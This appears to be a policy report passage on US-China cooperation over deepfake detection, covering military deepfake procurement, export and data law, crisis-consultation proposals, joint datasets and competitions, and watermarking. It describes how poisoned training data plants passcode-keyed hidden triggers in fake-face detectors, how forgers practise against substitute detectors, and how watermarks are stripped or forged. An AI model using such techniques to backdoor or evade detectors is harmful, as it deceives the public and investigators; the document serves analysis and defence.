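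Purchase requests have since made the military's interest clearer. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, including some for technology to generate deepfakes and some for technology to detect them. Most of the requests studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the military was experimenting. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual documents, so others can't easily check them. The requests also don't show that the military received or used the technology.

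Most of the evidence of actual operations concerns police and contractors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, forged documents, and operators who posed as US officials to intimidate critics. According to the user, staff in one operation spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a dissident who was still alive. OpenAI found matching material online but couldn't tie it to a particular operation.

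The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts in the first days of a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Somebody was evidently tracking what the platforms caught, as people who favour secrecy expect forgers to do. The campaign seems to have failed. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and most of its posts on X had no engagement.

OpenAI also banned accounts, probably run from mainland China, that asked for guidance on face-swapping software and for information about Americans. The company doesn't say whether anyone made a face swap. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another network from China that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for a covert campaign against new American data centres.

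Researchers at Vanderbilt University (2025) obtained nearly 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, and concluded that it had apparently run AI-driven propaganda campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy created synthetic personas that could mimic real people and compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, but Axios could not verify the documents. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to an opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

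GoLaxy's relationship with the state is also partly unclear. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) regards GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that sell tools for monitoring and steering public opinion. Most of these firms' customers are in China, including local governments, universities and hospitals. Some list military or security bodies as clients, though those bodies rarely disclose what they buy.

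Ohlberg warns against exaggerating what these firms can do abroad. The fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage, and most of the industry's systems still depend on human operators. But the operations have lacked people who write foreign languages well, and generative AI reduces that need. Chinese military researchers have complained of the same shortage among their own staff, according to a Pentagon report to Congress quoted by DefenseScoop (2025). A summary of RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024) describes China's results as limited so far but likely to improve with generative AI.

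An American official can therefore point to real covert campaigns, forged material, and a military that has tried to buy deepfake tools. None of these sources describes a Chinese unit testing a deepfake on an American detector before releasing it. The claim that one would do so is a prediction, though a reasonable one, because the operators already count the accounts they lose.

### American plans for deepfakes

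Chinese officials can cite documents too. In October 2022, US Special Operations Command added deepfake video to a public list of technologies it wanted. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023), it wanted the videos for influence operations and "digital deception". The command had earlier looked for tools to detect deepfakes in other people's campaigns.

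A later list, which The Intercept (2024) reviewed, was more specific about detection. Joint Special Operations Command wanted fake internet users with identity-card-quality photographs, video, audio and matching backgrounds for selfie videos. The result was to be "undetectable by social media algorithms". A good detector would be very useful to a unit with that aim, because the unit could test its fakes against it.

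These lists, like the Chinese ones, show what a military hoped to buy. Neither of The Intercept's articles gives an example of the US military releasing a deepfake video, but the United States has run covert campaigns with simpler tools. In 2022 Meta and Twitter removed a network of fake accounts that US Central Command operated, some of which had AI-generated profile pictures. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had used fake accounts to undermine foreign confidence in China's Covid vaccine.

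Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that Chinese military researchers widely believe the United States is developing AI propaganda tools or has already used them on China. One July 2023 article described an American "influence machine" that would generate content, aim it at individuals and spread it intensively. These researchers often retell news reports of American campaigns and use them to justify a Chinese response. The Pentagon assesses that Beijing considers some of its influence operations defensive for this reason.

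In *How Pentagon will fight ‘deepfakes’*, Lo, a columnist for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, contrasted US officials' alarm about foreign deepfakes with the Pentagon's interest in making even more convincing ones. If the United States proposed a joint detector, Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether it would catch American deepfakes.

### When a government wants some fakes to pass

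In the Brookings Institution paper *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) expect even democratic governments to be tempted to use deepfakes. For example, a deepfake of a Russian general ordering troops to leave a besieged Ukrainian city might let humanitarian relief in. They advise democracies not to use deepfakes in public propaganda, because democratic politics depend on an informed public. For other uses, they propose a "Deepfakes Equities Process", in which each agency that a deepfake might affect would have a say before its release.

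The model is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses when it finds a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Officials weigh the value of exploiting the flaw against the harm of leaving everyone else exposed, then either keep it secret or tell the maker. Byman and colleagues apply the idea only to making deepfakes, but a government faces a similar choice about detectors. If American analysts learn to recognise a Chinese generator's output, sharing the method would protect more people, but it would also show the generator's makers what to fix.

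A government that makes deepfakes has a further reason not to share detectors, because a detector that catches everyone's fakes also catches its own. An election official would want such a detector shared as widely as possible, while an intelligence officer with an operation under way would not. Daniel Byman, who has advised the State Department, told The Intercept that much of the US government wants the public to believe it is truthful, while other parts have the job of deceiving people. When either government refuses to share a detector, outsiders can't tell whether it is worried about the other side's fakes or protecting its own.

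Byman and colleagues also suggest an international code of conduct for governments' use of deepfakes. They admit that states already using deepfakes might be unenthusiastic, although even those states might want to protect hospitals and industry. A code would be hard to enforce without a way to recognise violations, which for unmarked fakes means a detector both sides trust.

### Four risks, applied to detectors

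*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) sets out four risks for rival states that work together on AI safety. Joint research could make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm. The paper discusses watermarks and provenance records within a research area it describes as relatively suitable for cooperation, but it doesn't assess detectors. Detectors are harder to share than watermarks or provenance records, because a forger can use a detector to practice evading it.

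Joint work on detection could make AI more capable, because developers can use a better detector to improve their generators, and Byman and colleagues expect them to. That would happen with any published detector, whoever built it, so cooperation adds to the risk only if it produces a better detector than the two countries would have published separately, or produces one sooner.

It is harder to say which country would gain more. The Chinese military has asked for deepfake detectors, so an American detector could help it see through American deception in a war. A Chinese detector could likewise help the American military see through Chinese deception. In peacetime the United States might gain more, if Byman and colleagues are right that deepfake propaganda damages democracies most. But they also cite scholars who think authoritarian governments are vulnerable to false information because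 they lack institutions to correct their mistakes.

A detector could also help a government watch its own citizens. An activist might use a synthetic face or voice to speak anonymously, and a detector would help the police find such videos. The Chinese firms that Ohlberg describes already sell officials software that flags online criticism early, and they could add a detector to it. An American laboratory might object to this use even if it created no military risk.

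Either country's collection of fakes could reveal sensitive information to the other, such as which operations its investigators had noticed and how they had obtained the files. Even a request for help with one kind of fake reveals that the country asking can't detect it.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals can sometimes limit what they reveal by agreeing in advance on what to share. Their example is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over each other's territory to take photographs, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Two countries could similarly agree to compare detectors only on clips from generators that anyone can download. They would learn less than from tests on real propaganda, but neither would have to reveal what its investigators had found.

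### Hidden triggers

Working together on detectors could give a rival an opening for harm, because a partner can sabotage a detector just by supplying training data. Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) showed in *Where the Devil Hides* that someone who tampers with a small part of a training set can make a detector respond to a hidden trigger, a faint pattern that people can't easily see. The detector gives the answer the saboteur chose when an image contains the pattern, and works normally otherwise.

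The researchers tested eight detectors of fake faces. Images with the trigger fooled them 90% to 100% of the time. On ordinary images, each detector's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its accuracy without the tampering, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. In one set of tests, the trigger made detectors classify real faces as fake. A government could use this to discredit genuine footage of its own abuses.

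Cao and Gong showed in 2021 that hidden triggers could defeat a detector. The newer triggers are also hard to find, because each depends on a secret passcode. In tests, wrong passcodes, including some very similar to the right one, fooled the detectors less than 9% of the time. An inspector who suspected sabotage could therefore run many trials without finding anything.

This weakens the case for sharing examples instead of methods, because a laboratory that trains on a partner's clips has to trust whoever sent them. The laboratory can reduce the danger by using the clips only to test its detector, since a trigger gets in through training, or by asking which generator and settings the partner used and making similar clips itself. Neither precaution helps if the laboratory needs to train on fakes collected from the internet and can't make its own.

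Bucknall and colleagues instead recommend building joint verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who find a backdoor. That would work less well for a detector, because outsiders might not find the trigger without its passcode, and forgers could study the detector in the meantime.

None of this shows that any state has sabotaged a detector. The researchers, who work at Ocean University of China, warned both American and Chinese developers by publishing their results. A government that planned to use the technique would presumably have preferred that they not publish.

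### What the law allows

Bucknall and colleagues describe the checks that researchers already face. Universities tend to ask them to consider whether someone could misuse their results, whether a foreign partner has military links, and whether the partner is on a sanctions list. American researchers may also have to consult the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology subject to US export controls. Few of these checks take account of how a particular technology works. For example, a researcher sharing a detector's weights and one sharing a list of test results would both answer yes if asked whether their project involves AI.

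The most important American rule for detection research is an exemption from export controls. The US Export Administration Regulations don't apply to information and most software that are publicly available without restriction. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists would normally publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. An American university can therefore publish a detector for the whole world, including the Chinese military, without an export licence.

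The exemption depends on publishing. If an American and a Chinese laboratory agree to keep their detector between themselves, so that forgers can't practise on it, the regulations apply. The project can still be legal, because most ordinary software can go to China without a licence. But the American laboratory would generally need one to send the detector to any organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations. In 2019 the department added SenseTime and iFlytek, Chinese companies known for face recognition and speech technology. The law therefore makes it easier to publish a detector than to share it privately with one partner, even though people worried about forgers would advise sharing it privately.

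Other American rules apply to people and data. Researchers who seek federal grants must disclose foreign positions and funding, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federal research awards. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts commercial deals that would give Chinese organisations bulk personal data about Americans. For biometric data, such as face images and voice prints, the rule covers data on more than about 1,000 people. Many datasets for training detectors are larger than that, though the rule makes exceptions for material already openly available.

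The science agreement between the two governments does little to help them work together on detection. They first signed it in 1979, let it lapse in August 2024, and renewed it for five years that December. The new version covers only basic research, and the State Department said the agreement would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. University researchers can work together without the agreement, but it would offer little support to government laboratories that wanted to build a detector jointly.

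In 2020 China also added speech synthesis and some speech-recognition technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export. A Chinese laboratory might therefore need permission to explain how its voice generator works to a foreign partner that wants to learn to detect it. Sending recordings would raise fewer questions under the catalogue, because a recording is not the technology that produced it.

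Recordings and videos of real people fall under China's data laws. Under rules from March 2024, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it exports sensitive personal information, including biometric data, on 10,000 or more people within a year. The rules exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor data that the state classes as important. Clips of invented people should therefore be easier to send abroad than deepfakes of real ones. Another law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval, which complicates joint work even on fraud.

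A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies that make network products to report software security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. It also forbids people to share undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Microsoft has responded to the reporting duty by limiting the technical details about flaws that it gives some Chinese partners.

It isn't clear whether a detector's blind spot would count as a security flaw. If it did, a Chinese company selling a jointly built detector might have to tell the government about the blind spot before anyone had fixed it, and a Chinese researcher who noticed it might not be free to tell an American colleague. An American partner would then have to assume that the Chinese state could learn about the detector's blind spots early, even if the Chinese scientists involved were trustworthy.

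### Copying, access and "overstretched" security

Disputes over copying have made American companies more suspicious of Chinese ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they had used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Both companies compete with the ones they accused. AI developers routinely use distillation on their own models, so the dispute is mainly about permission.

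A partner with unlimited queries could copy a detector in the same way, then practise evading the copy without the owner seeing. An owner who has just seen a chatbot copied is likely to want strict limits on queries or a ban on foreign users.

American companies have already restricted access to their general models. Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China. These limits slow people down but don't keep them out. The accounts that asked ChatGPT about face-swapping software connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

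China's foreign ministry regularly objects that the United States defines national security too broadly in order to hold back Chinese technology. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also opposed exclusive groups and ideological lines in AI. The two governments have still talked, including at a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But Beijing can fairly complain that Washington often treats all of AI as a single sensitive subject.

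The complaint is strongest for work that reveals little. Neither military would learn much about the other's propaganda from a shared test for cloned voices in bank fraud, and forgers can already download many detectors. The complaint is weaker for a detector that either government would rely on in a crisis, given what both militaries have tried to buy. Chinese law also defines security broadly. A Chinese bank would need Beijing's approval to send recordings of 10,000 customers to an American laboratory to help train a fraud detector, even if Washington had no objection.

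## The case for working together, and what has been done

Each government has reason to hide its detectors if the other is the forger, but many people who work for neither government can also make a convincing fake. Suppose a stock speculator or a third country's intelligence service made a fake video of a Chinese coastguard ship ramming a boat with American sailors aboard. Washington and Beijing would both be victims and would both want to find out quickly that the video was fake, and neither would have a forgery of its own to protect.

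Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a broader version of this argument in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun lists the damage deepfakes do to social trust among the risks no country can handle alone, and hopes that focusing on such risks will help the two countries see each other as more than competitors.

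### Hours to spread, days to check

The case for cooperation is strongest in a crisis, because a fake can spread faster than anyone can check it. Dong Ting, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Sun, points out in *Beyond Accusation* (2026) that people can make a realistic video in minutes and that it can do its damage within hours, while professional forensic checks take days or weeks. By the time investigators have an answer, diplomats may have protested and platforms may have acted. Dong thinks a national leader could hardly ask an angry public to wait.

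Distrust makes this worse, because officials who expect the worst of the other country may decide within hours that its government made an unexplained video. Dong therefore wants the two governments to worry about stability before they worry about the truth.

Dong gives no source for the figure of days or weeks, and a detector can produce a score in seconds. But the detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did so badly on the newest video generators that no government should base its response on that score alone. Someone still has to look for the original file, the person who filmed it and other footage of the same event, and that takes time.

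### Dong Ting's proposals

Dong's main proposal is a consultation window for major incidents involving AI-generated content. The two governments would have a few hours to consult and verify before either responded politically. This arrangement would add to the crisis channels they already have.

The model for Dong's window is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong credits it with giving leaders a few extra hours to think, though it settled none of the larger disputes. The comparison is imperfect because the hotline sped up messages, while Dong's window would slow down responses.

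A few hours is also much less than the days or weeks that forensic checks take. The window could still help, because the government depicted in a video often knows things that no detector can find out. China's coastguard knows where its ships were, and the Pentagon knows whether a general gave a certain speech. But the other side has to believe what it is told. A government whose ship did ram a boat could use the window to call the video fake, and a government that had made a fake could use it to let the fake spread.

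Whether to wait depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that 20 of every 100 such videos are fake and that consultation exposes half of those. Waiting would then prevent 10 mistaken responses and delay 80 justified ones. Waiting is worthwhile only if a mistaken response does more than eight times as much harm as a delay of a few hours. A mistaken military alert could easily do far more harm than that, but a mistaken protest note might not, because diplomats can withdraw it.

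Dong also wants the two countries' provenance standards to be compatible, so that each can read the labels that the other's tools attach to images. Investigators could then trace an image and see whether anyone had altered it. This would help with ordinary synthetic media and careless forgers, but not with careful ones.

The last proposal is for each country to put more of its official records and primary documents online in machine-readable form. Dong expects future influence operations to target AI assistants as well as people, since low-quality material online today may turn up years from now as background in an assistant's answers about Taiwan or trade. Better records would give fact-checkers and AI models something to check claims against. They would help less on subjects where the two governments' records contradict each other, which probably include Taiwan.

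None of these proposals requires either country to share a detector, or even to admit that it has one. That makes them easier to accept than joint development, and they mostly avoid the four risks of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues describe. The window comes closest to raising these risks, because a government that explains how it knows a video is fake may reveal how it collects intelligence.

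### What the official talks cover

Dong has followed US-China discussions of AI for years and finds that they have barely covered disinformation. The agenda has grown to include military AI, the risks of the most advanced models, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Disinformation tends to come up internationally only when one country accuses another of it.

The official talks of late 2026 fit that description. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xiao and colleagues. The first session was held in September as part of trade talks in New York. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

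At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

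In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

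Neither the governments' wording on the dialogue nor Bessent's preview of its agenda mentions synthetic media. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, AI agents that escape control, military use and mass surveillance as shared concerns. But Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is broad enough to include deepfakes.

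The incident channel could therefore carry warnings about fakes if the governments agreed that a fake can count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, says that much depends on whether the text defines "incident", and suggests a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash as possible examples. A deepfake of a central banker could cause a market crash, so a definition that didn't mention deepfakes might still cover some of them.

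The channel that experts describe would suit other emergencies better than deepfakes. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. That could work for an AI agent that breaks into a website, because the company running the agent can find out what it did. But the developer of a generator that anyone can download may never learn about a fake made with it, so the warning would probably have to come from the government or company that the fake targets.

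The channel's usefulness would also depend on how serious an incident had to be to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A fake video might not meet that test until it had provoked the response that Dong wants to prevent. The channel would need to accept warnings about fakes that had not yet hurt anyone, and its staff might then get far more warnings than they could handle.

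Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved almost as much as US-China relations currently allow. If so, adding deepfakes to a channel the governments have already promised to build is more realistic than negotiating a separate agreement.

### Where their rules already agree

The two countries' policies on AI-generated content are closer than their diplomacy suggests. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and other bodies. They read the documents in their original languages and rated how far the two countries agreed on each topic.

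They found significant overlap on the need to label AI-generated content and trace where it came from. American companies had promised to develop labels, and Chinese standards, laws and draft laws called for hidden identifiers and ways to trace content. The overall rating for watermarking was only "moderate", meaning the countries partly agreed but with important differences. Agreement on privacy was weak, which matters for anyone who wants to exchange recordings of real people. American documents also expressed much more concern about AI's power to persuade, although Chinese rules have long covered algorithms that can mobilise the public.

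The agreement covers labels but not detectors, and it may be out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect some American interests, such as influence over technical standards, to outlast changes of administration. The companies' promises also don't depend on the order.

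Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on provenance standards, bring in Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. Companies could do this without waiting for the official dialogue. It is also the most direct way to get Dong's cross-border labels.

### Datasets and competitions

Researchers from the two countries have publicly collaborated on detection for years. In an early project, Lyu's group in New York State and researchers at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences made Celeb-DF, a collection of more than 5,000 face-swap videos of celebrities, and released it to other researchers. Its first author, Yuezun Li, had also worked on the eye-blinking detector and later co-wrote the study of hidden triggers while at Ocean University of China, so his research is hard to assign to one country.

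People who obtained Celeb-DF got examples of fakes but no detector. They could see what other researchers might train on and train their own detectors. The collection covered only one or two ways of making a fake, so a detector trained on it could learn little about others.

A later collaboration addressed a fault that can hurt people in both countries. Detectors tend to wrongly flag real images of people with darker skin more often than those of people with lighter skin. For a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, organisers from Purdue University, the University at Buffalo, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere asked entrants to build detectors that were both accurate and fair. AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?* (2026) reports that entrants received more than 1.2 million fake faces, made in 37 ways, and 400,000 real ones, with information on gender and skin tone.

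The top two teams won by calling every image fake. The competition measured fairness by comparing results across six groups of people. A detector that flags everything catches all the fakes and wrongly flags all the real faces in every group, so the gap between groups is zero. But it was right only half the time, so it was too inaccurate to use. The organisers now want researchers to report how accuracy and fairness trade off at several settings.

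The result embarrassed the organisers, but it was useful. It exposed a flaw in the test that would have misled developers in either country, and nobody had to reveal a secret detector to find it. The organisers published a paper on the entrants' methods, which is close to releasing an untrained model publicly on the scale used by Leibowicz and colleagues. The US National Science Foundation helped fund the work, so American public money was still supporting open research with a Chinese state institution.

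The largest recent competition, run by the Chinese payments company Ant Group in 2024, was more a Chinese project than a joint one. It attracted 1,500 teams from around the world, according to *Inclusion 2024 — Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection* (Li, 2025). The organisers named in the paper were Chinese and Singaporean companies, universities and research bodies, so any Americans involved took part as entrants, although the competition ran on Kaggle, an American website.

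Ant Group and its partners gave entrants labelled training data from a collection of more than 900,000 face images and 600,000 videos with sound, but kept one test set hidden. Each team could submit results on a public test set twice a day for eight days, or 16 times at most, and see its scores, which covered the whole test set rather than individual items. The top 20 teams in each of the two tracks, one for images and one for video with sound, then handed over their code and trained models. The organisers ran these on the hidden test set, which counted for 60% of the final mark.

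The test data included kinds of forgery that the training data lacked, so the competition measured generalization. The winning image team reported that one standard network had an AUC of 0.99 on the validation data but 0.93 on the public test. The team raised the score to 0.98 by sorting the training images into 20 clusters of similar forgeries, training seven networks on different selections of them, and averaging the results. But on data from Facebook's 2020 contest, a version of the team's method trained on older fakes scored only 0.83. That contest's winning detector, which the team included for reference, scored 0.81.

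Li's paper explains the methods of the top three teams in each track, which is again close to publishing an untrained model, and encourages the teams to release their code. But the organisers received much more than the public, because a foreign team that reached the final gave a Chinese company its trained model, and with it everything needed to practise against the detector. An American laboratory that did the same without publishing the model couldn't rely on the export exemption for published work. For someone worried about which government sees a detector, that private handover is a bigger concern than the published paper.

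### Joint standards

The Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu have also worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta to develop security standards for large language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. They did so through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based group set up in 2023 under a United Nations framework. The standards cover problems such as data leaks and model tampering rather than detectors, but they show that rival companies can agree on security requirements while their governments restrict each other's technology.

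The measures for scoring detectors that China's Li Wenyu presented at the ITU workshop are more relevant. But two groups can agree on a measure such as AUC and still use different test data, and the last two contests show how much a score depends on the data and the threshold.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have made more progress on vocabulary than the standards bodies. Their unofficial dialogue on AI and security, which began in 2019 and has met 14 times, produced a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) notes that the glossary has no route into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. A consultation window would need this sort of preparation, because two officials with a few hours to discuss a video wouldn't have time to argue over what counts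 as "synthetic".

The table compares what each project revealed.

| Project | What it shared | What others learned about a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | Fake and real videos | Nothing directly |
| Fairness competition | Labelled face images and a paper on entrants' methods | The methods, without the weights |
| Ant Group's challenge | Training data, test scores and the winners' methods | The public learned the methods; the organisers also got the finalists' trained models |
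| World Digital Technology Academy | Security standards for language models | Nothing |

### Has open collaboration armed forgers?

People who favour secrecy can object that this work has already helped forgers, and the experiments suggest how it could. Mamede and colleagues found that a substitute detector is better for forgers to practise on if it was trained on the same fakes as the target. Anyone with a copy of Ant Group's training data can therefore build a better substitute for any detector trained on it. The bigger and more popular a shared collection becomes, the more detectors this affects.

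To show that this joint work has helped forgers, someone would need to find a forger who used a joint dataset or a published method from one of these competitions and would have done worse without it. The eye-blinking detector, the best-known case of forgers catching up with published research, doesn't qualify because it came from an American university and accounts of it don't identify any forger who learned from the paper. OpenAI's reports on Chinese operations describe people who asked for help with face-swapping software, which has little to do with detection research.

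The lack of a documented case isn't very reassuring, because a forger who succeeded this way would have no reason to admit it, and investigators would struggle to tell where the skill came from. The laboratory results are better evidence, and they point to a risk from public detectors in general, since the attackers in those experiments practised on whatever was available, regardless of which countries' researchers had made it. One more open dataset adds little to what forgers can already download, unless it contains many new kinds of fake. Ant Group's dataset does, with more than 80 ways of faking images and more than 100 of faking video and sound, but that variety also makes it useful for training detectors.

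Ending joint projects would not keep datasets and detectors from forgers. Ant Group and its partners released their data without an American co-organiser, and American universities can lawfully publish detectors without a Chinese partner. If researchers in the two countries stopped working together but kept publishing separately, forgers would lose only the work that neither side could have produced alone, and defenders in both countries would lose it too.

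## Ways to share a detector's verdicts without revealing how it works

A Chinese newsroom with a suspicious video needs only a verdict, and an American laboratory might supply one without revealing its detector's weights or method. Most arguments against sharing a detector assume instead that the user can study it. There are several ways to share only verdicts, and they differ in what each side still learns about the other.

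### Hosted services

The simplest way is a hosted service, which gives users verdicts but not the detector itself. The owner decides who can use the service, how often, and how much detail they get.

Google at first chose who could use its website that checks files for its SynthID watermark. In its *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, Google DeepMind asked applicants for the name and web address of their news outlet and warned that it might not select them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google opened the site on 6 October 2026 to anyone who signs in. Google still sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. The site shows only whether it found a watermark and in which parts of a recording, so forgers don't get a score they could use to improve their fakes.

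The Gemini app, which offers the same kind of check, lets a user check about ten images in any 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. At that rate, checking 1,000 images from one account would take about 100 days. Vetting users, as Google did at first, makes it harder for a forger to get extra accounts.

A hosted service keeps the detector's workings secret but lets the host see every file a user submits. Rijo reports that Google deletes uploads after returning the results but keeps a fingerprint of each one for 24 hours. A journalist may not mind, but suppose China's foreign ministry asked an American host to check a video of a collision at sea. The host would learn that Beijing had the video, took it seriously and couldn't judge it alone. If Chinese intelligence had intercepted the video, the upload might also reveal how. The host could promise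 to delete the file, but the ministry couldn't verify that it had.

The ministry would also have to trust the host's answer. If an American agency had made the video, the host might come under pressure to call it genuine. The ministry could test the host by submitting fakes of its own, but those tests would not catch a host that lied about only one important video.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from cryptography, partly solve this problem. They let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. *DHMark* (2026) describes PVMark, which does this for watermark detectors so that outsiders can audit a check without learning the secret key. A host could use such a proof to show that it ran the agreed program on the ministry's file. The proof wouldn't show that the program was accurate. Proving each verdict would also take a lot of computing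 power, because a large deepfake detector does far more arithmetic than a simple watermark check.

### Watermarks with a secret key

A watermark detector checks for a signal that the generator's maker added on purpose, so the detector's owner doesn't have to hide which artifacts reveal a fake. In most schemes, the main secret is a key.

In one common text-watermarking scheme that NIST describes, a program divides the vocabulary into new "green" and "red" lists before the generator picks each word, and the generator favours green words. In the private version, nobody can reproduce the lists without the key. A detector with the key recreates them and counts the green words. If half the words are green each time, a person who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage. The chance of using 140 or more by luck is less than one in ten million, so a passage with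 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked generator.

Anyone else who gets the key can recreate the lists, then add the watermark to text the generator didn't produce or remove it from text it did. This is why the makers of such schemes normally check text themselves instead of giving partners the key.

Forged watermarks may be the bigger danger between rival states. A government embarrassed by a genuine video could add an American company's watermark to it and invite everyone to check. The company's own detector would then report that AI had made or edited the footage.

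SynthID's image watermark uses two neural networks. An encoder adds an invisible pattern to a finished image, and a decoder looks for it (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). The version that Google offers to partners can also hide a 136-bit message, which could identify the company whose generator made the image.

Google considered running both networks itself, offering them to other companies as a service, or releasing them publicly. Gowal and colleagues warn that removing the watermark is particularly easy once the networks are public. Releasing one version could also help people attack similar versions that Google keeps private, just as forgers can practise on one deepfake detector to fool another. The team mainly aims to make large-scale attacks too expensive for people who don't have the weights, and doesn't expect to stop a determined attacker who has them.

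If the encoder had a weakness, Google couldn't fully fix it, because it can update the decoder at any time but can't change the watermark in images that people have already downloaded. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to company figures that Rijo cites.

Private watermarks are also inconvenient, because each company's detector recognises only certain marks. Google's site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Meta's experimental checker recognises images from its latest models but not from earlier ones, according to Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available*. A newsroom with a file of unknown origin might have to show it to several American companies and several Chinese ones.

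### How well SynthID survives

In Google's own tests of SynthID, Gowal and colleagues ran the partner version on 10,000 images after 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression, rotation and added text. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, the decoder found 99.72% of the watermarks even with every change at its most severe. The next best system found 83.37%.

Those are changes ordinary users make, and the results are less clear when someone is trying to defeat the watermark. In April 2026 a developer said he had decoded SynthID. By his own account, the watermark was still there, and he had only kept the decoder from reading it. Google denied that his tool could systematically remove watermarks, according to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, but a forger only needs to make them unreadable to the decoder.

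*Beyond Generation* (2026) cites a finding that even basic alterations can weaken SynthID's signal in images. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's results, because a decoder may still recognise a weakened signal.

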